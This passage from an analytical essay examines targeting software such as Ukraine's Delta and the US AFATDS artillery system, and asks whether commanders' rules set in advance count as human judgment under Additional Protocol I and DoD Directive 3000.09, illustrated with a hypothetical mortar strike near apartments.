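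If the operator in Andreasen's example mistakenly labels a Ukrainian truck as Russian, every authorized user in the area sees it labeled Russian. Three officers might then agree that it is a target, though all three are relying on the same record, much as the Patriot batteries near Karbala seemed to confirm each other's reports. Any of them could check the video, but an officer who has only minutes to act and already sees a label may not open it.

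Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, told Kirichenko that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire". That is plausible, since Delta's map shows friendly positions and another Delta program identifies friendly drones, but she gave no figures. Andreasen lists stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and compromised accounts among the conditions that units should train for, but he doesn't describe a strike that any of them caused.

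Officials mostly talk about speed. Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's AI center, told the Times that the side that decides faster will have the advantage. His team has built SPECTR, a chat assistant that answers questions from Delta's data, and commanders will soon be able to test it when planning attacks. Andreasen suggests a better measure for exercises, the time from detection to a *correct* decision. None of the Ukrainian speed claims includes the share of decisions that were correct.

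These functions need a connection to Delta's servers, which are in other countries, out of reach of Russian missiles. Front-line units mostly connect through Starlink. Shipovich said Delta can work offline. A phone can presumably still show the last map it received, but it cannot show that a neighboring crew has just taken a target or that a friendly patrol has moved. Andreasen wants units to practice with the cloud cut off and to have procedures for working until it returns.

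Unlike an artillery crew, a drone pilot usually sees the target through the drone's camera until the last moment. If a wrong marker sends the drone to a Ukrainian truck, the pilot may recognize it and turn away. Some drones can follow a target by themselves over the final stretch, after a person has selected it. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to fly that part by hand, because they hit more often and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong thing. They use automatic tracking mainly when jamming breaks the link and they can no longer see what the drone is about to hit.

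## Whether rules set in advance count as human judgment

A Ukrainian duty officer who sends a drone after a vehicle marked on Delta can look at the vehicle first. With AFATDS, guns may attack a target that nobody at any headquarters has considered. Suppose a commander decides at six in the morning that requests to fire on enemy mortars need no review. At noon an observer reports a mortar, and because no intervention point applies, AFATDS sends the request straight to a battery. The observer judged that the object was a mortar. Lawyers, officials and campaigners disagree about whether the commander's decision six hours earlier was also a judgment about this attack.

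### The legal duties

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding law.

*Distinction*, in Article 48, means directing operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids both attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as shelling not aimed at a specific military objective. Its rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

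Article 57 also requires *precautions*. People must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Weapon-target pairing is a choice of weapon, so the duty to take precautions applies directly to a step that AFATDS automates.

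Article 57 places the duties to verify the target and choose the weapon carefully on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That wording can cover an officer who fills in a table as well as one who approves a mission. Switzerland at first accepted these duties only for commanders at battalion level and above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. The article does not specify who must cancel an attack, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its commentary on the protocol, reads that duty as falling primarily on the people carrying out the attack.

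The protocol applies these duties to "an attack", which can be more than one shot. Britain stated on ratification that it would judge military advantage from the attack as a whole. A commander who plans a two-hour bombardment of a defended ridge can therefore weigh it once, beforehand. It is much harder to treat strikes on every mortar the enemy may fire over the next three days as one attack, because the commander does not yet know where the mortars will be, and the expected civilian harm depends on the place.

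A staff can still meet part of the duty during planning by drawing a no-fire area around a hospital or ruling out certain shells near villages. But the duty to cancel an attack depends on facts that appear only once the attack is under way. What is "feasible" depends partly on the time available, so bypassing a headquarters while a mortar is shelling friendly troops isn't automatically unlawful.

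### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

The directive's text may have changed recently. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, which passed in early September. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the directive's senior-level review of weapons as in use. The latest publicly confirmed version is from January 2023.

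Under that version, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology. The same question could therefore apply to a table of rules from the 1990s and to a new AI model.

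In the noon example, the observer picked out the mortar, and the software ranked the request and named the battery. The directive expressly lets a semi-autonomous system prioritize selected targets and time the shot. Such a system is exempt from the approval by three senior officials that most new autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. AFATDS would probably be exempt too, but the directive may not apply to it, because it excludes unguided munitions, which include ordinary shells, and systems that are not weapon systems.

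The directive's definitions make it hard to argue that the commander selected the target by filling in the table. A specific target group means something like one particular formation of tanks. The directive excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank, so "enemy mortars" on a high-payoff target list would not qualify either. Only the observer's report can count as the selection, though it also fits slightly awkwardly, since the observer asked for fire and operates no weapon.

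Rules set in advance are harder to count as human judgment when there is no observer. In the 4th Infantry Division's automatic attacks on guns that its radars had detected, nobody picked out the particular gun. By the 2023 definitions this looks like automatic target selection, except that a crew still had to fire. Firing could count as operator intervention, even though the crew had only gun settings and could not judge the target.

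In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande propose extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs force. They want the United States to adopt more autonomy quickly, but object that a definition limited to drones and munitions leaves the software that makes the lethal decision outside the rules on testing and accountability. An article in Just Security argues only that the directive needs tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse its categories. U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire, and listed targeting recommendations alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

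Even a wider definition might not cover the commander's table. Wood and Hamilton distinguish a legal review of each weapon, the policy review under the directive, and testing. All three examine a product, mostly before soldiers use it. A brigade enters its settings later, for example on the morning of an operation. The directive does require monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, but the organization that owns the system does this over months or years. A brigade would not learn from it that the morning's settings were wrong by the afternoon.

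A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The 2023 text requires less, since it allows weapons that select targets without an operator if senior officials approve them. Responsibility also differs from judgment, because an army can hold a commander responsible for the noon attack whether or not the commander thought about it.

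### Judgment during planning

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, makes the best-known case for counting decisions made beforehand as human judgment. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people in the debate picture one operator deciding at the moment of firing, while in practice many people share control over an attack. Some choose the objectives, others estimate the damage or give legal advice, and a commander approves the result. She describes an air strike in which pilots release guided bombs at coordinates that other people have chosen and checked. The pilots may add very little, but few people would say the strike lacked human control.

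This describes artillery well, since gun crews have almost never seen their targets. The people who write the tables also have hours to think, argue with one another and ask a lawyer, unlike someone reviewing requests as they arrive. An officer who approves the hundredth request of the day in ten seconds may contribute less judgment than they did. A Patriot crew decided to launch at the Tornado in 2003, and having a human make that decision did not save the aircraft because the crew's information was wrong.

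But the air strike in Ekelhof's example had a known target, and somebody had looked at that site and considered what stood near it. The officers who wrote "mortars: attack immediately" had not looked at any site, so nobody who contributed to the noon attack had considered the target's surroundings. Each person may also assume that somebody else checked the surroundings.

Her argument therefore supports some advance rules much better than others. White, the former trainer at the National Training Center, would clear fires in advance for a zone over an expected enemy artillery position that the staff had studied and told everyone about, which is close to a planned strike. The 4th Infantry Division's rule covered everything beyond a line, including places nobody had examined.

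### Judgment about the particular attack

The ICRC wants people to judge each attack more directly. Its 2021 position on autonomous weapons recommended limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of their use, partly to allow human judgment "in relation to a specific attack". It worries that the person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Article 36, the British group that popularized the phrase "meaningful human control", also asked for control over individual attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the American directive and called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

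These groups were writing about weapons that find their own targets, which is closer to the radar case than to the noon mortar. Applying their standard to the mortar still shows a gap in the human judgment. The observer made a judgment about this mortar, but mainly about distinction. Proportionality also depends on what is near the mortar and which weapon is used against it. The observer can see some of what is nearby, but the software chooses the weapon after the observer has reported.

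An observer who hears in time which battery will fire, as in the voice procedure, and knows what the shells do may be the only person who knows both facts. The observer could therefore provide the human judgment without having the power to approve the attack, provided they can stop it.

Soldiers have good reasons to object to review at every attack. Delay can kill the people an enemy mortar is firing at. A reviewer who sees only "mortar" and a map reference cannot weigh civilian harm and will probably learn to click "approve". Armies also relied on standing orders long before computers, including the letter "I" in the attack guidance matrix. These are strong objections to a review that adds no new information, but weaker objections to asking the observer "Are there civilians near it?", which takes a few seconds and gets an answer that no table contains.

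Allied armies also use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American phrase "human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". A commander who sets a rule in the morning and has staff watch all day as the rule releases missions could reasonably claim oversight, even if nobody judged each mission.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would define semi-autonomous weapons by their targets, which must be individual targets or specific groups "previously selected by a human operator". "Previously" sets no time limit, so a target that somebody chose yesterday would count. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report on another provision, which aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A commander could argue that writing a table in advance exercises that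 authority.

The treaty that campaigners want is unlikely to settle this question soon. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 countries backed binding rules at a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026. But Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open.

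Whether such an instrument would cover fire-control software depends on its definitions. A draft that delegates discussed in 2025 described systems that identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention. Howitzers with human crews would seem to fall outside that description. Løvold also quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots on "AI in the targeting cycle", a broader phrase that could include software that only recommends targets or weapons. The phrase might still exclude AFATDS as Hester and Mann described it in 1996, because most people now would not call its tables and weighted scores AI.

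### Ranking and refusal

Important choices remain after somebody has named a target, though both sides of that argument can make it sound otherwise. A battery with ten requests and shells for five will not attack all ten, so the order of the queue helps determine which people come under fire. A denied request may spare a family living near the target, or leave an infantry platoon under machine-gun fire. Klaudia Klonowska, an international lawyer, has argued that states should put decision-support software through the legal reviews they give new weapons, because it influences what commanders decide.

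The AFATDS mission value partly supports this argument, because none of its four criteria measures danger to civilians. Article 57 requires an attacker choosing between objectives that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose one observer reports a mortar in an orchard and another reports an identical mortar beside a school. If the second observer has priority of fires, the mortar beside the school scores higher, unless somebody has drawn a restriction around the school.

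Defenders of the software are right that influencing an attack is not enough to make something a weapon. Paper maps also influence attacks, and a law that treated every military spreadsheet as a weapon would be unworkable. Defenders can also argue that commanders have always ranked targets and that the computer only applies their ranking, but this argument works only if the weights match the commander's intended priorities. In the earlier example with invented scores, changing the weights reversed the order of a tank and a truck. A commander who approved those weights without seeing that effect did not really decide which of the two to attack first.

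### When the fighting moves into a town

In an invented version of the noon attack, the commander writes the morning's rule for open farmland. Enemy mortars are on the high-payoff list, requests to fire on them go through without review, and the attack methods table specifies two volleys of high explosive. The enemy retreats faster than expected, and by noon the leading company is on the edge of a town. The staff had planned to reach it the next day, so nobody has drawn restrictions there.

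An observer sees a mortar firing from a courtyard 100 metres from an apartment block. The report is a minute old, and the laser range finder gives a good position. The target passes every filter, breaks no recorded restriction and scores well above the artillery cutoff. AFATDS sends the fire mission to a battery, as it would if the mortar were in a field.

Several people could notice the problem, but each has only part of the information.

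| Person | Knows | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The mortar is near apartments | Which weapon the software will choose, and that no headquarters will review the request |
| Brigade fire support officer | The fighting has reached the town | That this request exists, because it did not stop |
| Staff officer who filled in the tables | The rule assumed open country | Where the leading company is now |
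| Gun crew | The direction, elevation, shell and number of rounds | What is near the target |

The commander approved the rule and remains answerable for it, but cannot watch every request. The brigade fire support officer, who follows the battle and can ask for different settings, is probably best placed to act, but may not be prompted to check them. Each headquarters the request passes through has a record of it, and a detailed map would show the target among buildings, but an officer has to look at these to notice a problem. The published accounts of AFATDS do not describe a warning that guidance is six hours old or that the staff wrote it for different ground. A screen that showed the age of the guidance beside each mission, and flagged unreviewed missions in built-up areas, would at least give somebody a reason to ask whether the guidance still applied.

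#### Why the choice of weapon matters

Even if the observer is right that the mortar is a lawful target, the attack could still be unlawful because of the weapon. Suppose the battery fires 12 shells, and half its shells generally land within 100 metres of the aim point. On average, six of the 12 will land farther from the mortar than the apartment block is, scattered in all directions. If half land within 50 metres, and the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the average falls to 0.75 shells. With a guided shell that usually lands within 10 metres, the average is practically zero.

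The size of the explosion also matters because a shell that lands between the mortar and the apartment block can injure people inside without hitting the building. Shells that scatter bomblets endanger a wide area, and some bomblets fail to explode and can injure residents later. A guided shell's accuracy helps only if the target's position is right, since a shell aimed at a map reference that is 100 metres off could hit the apartments.

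The attack methods table that Hester and Mann describe has the same entry for a mortar in a courtyard and a mortar in a field. Neither the table nor the calculation AFATDS makes when the listed method is too weak includes an estimate of harm to people nearby. The staff could prepare a second set of tables for towns, but somebody would have to switch to it in time.

#### Making the rule run out

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon should complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask an operator for more input. The directive does not apply to AFATDS, but a commander can limit a routing rule in a similar way. Odierno and Swingle wrote that units could set AFATDS's conditions by area, so the commander could let requests through unreviewed only inside a stretch of farmland that the staff had examined. Once the fighting left that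 area, requests would stop for review, even if everyone had forgotten about the rule.

The reverse setting, which stops requests only inside towns the staff has marked, would have let this one through because nobody had marked the town.

Limiting the rule by area would cause delays for a division moving as fast as the Third Infantry Division did in Iraq. The division would keep leaving the areas its staff had examined, and every request would then wait for an officer, including requests from soldiers under mortar fire. "At my command" missions, which the Third Infantry Division used, might shorten the wait. The howitzer crews could aim and load while the fire support officer asked the observer what was around the courtyard and whether a smaller or more accurate weapon would do.
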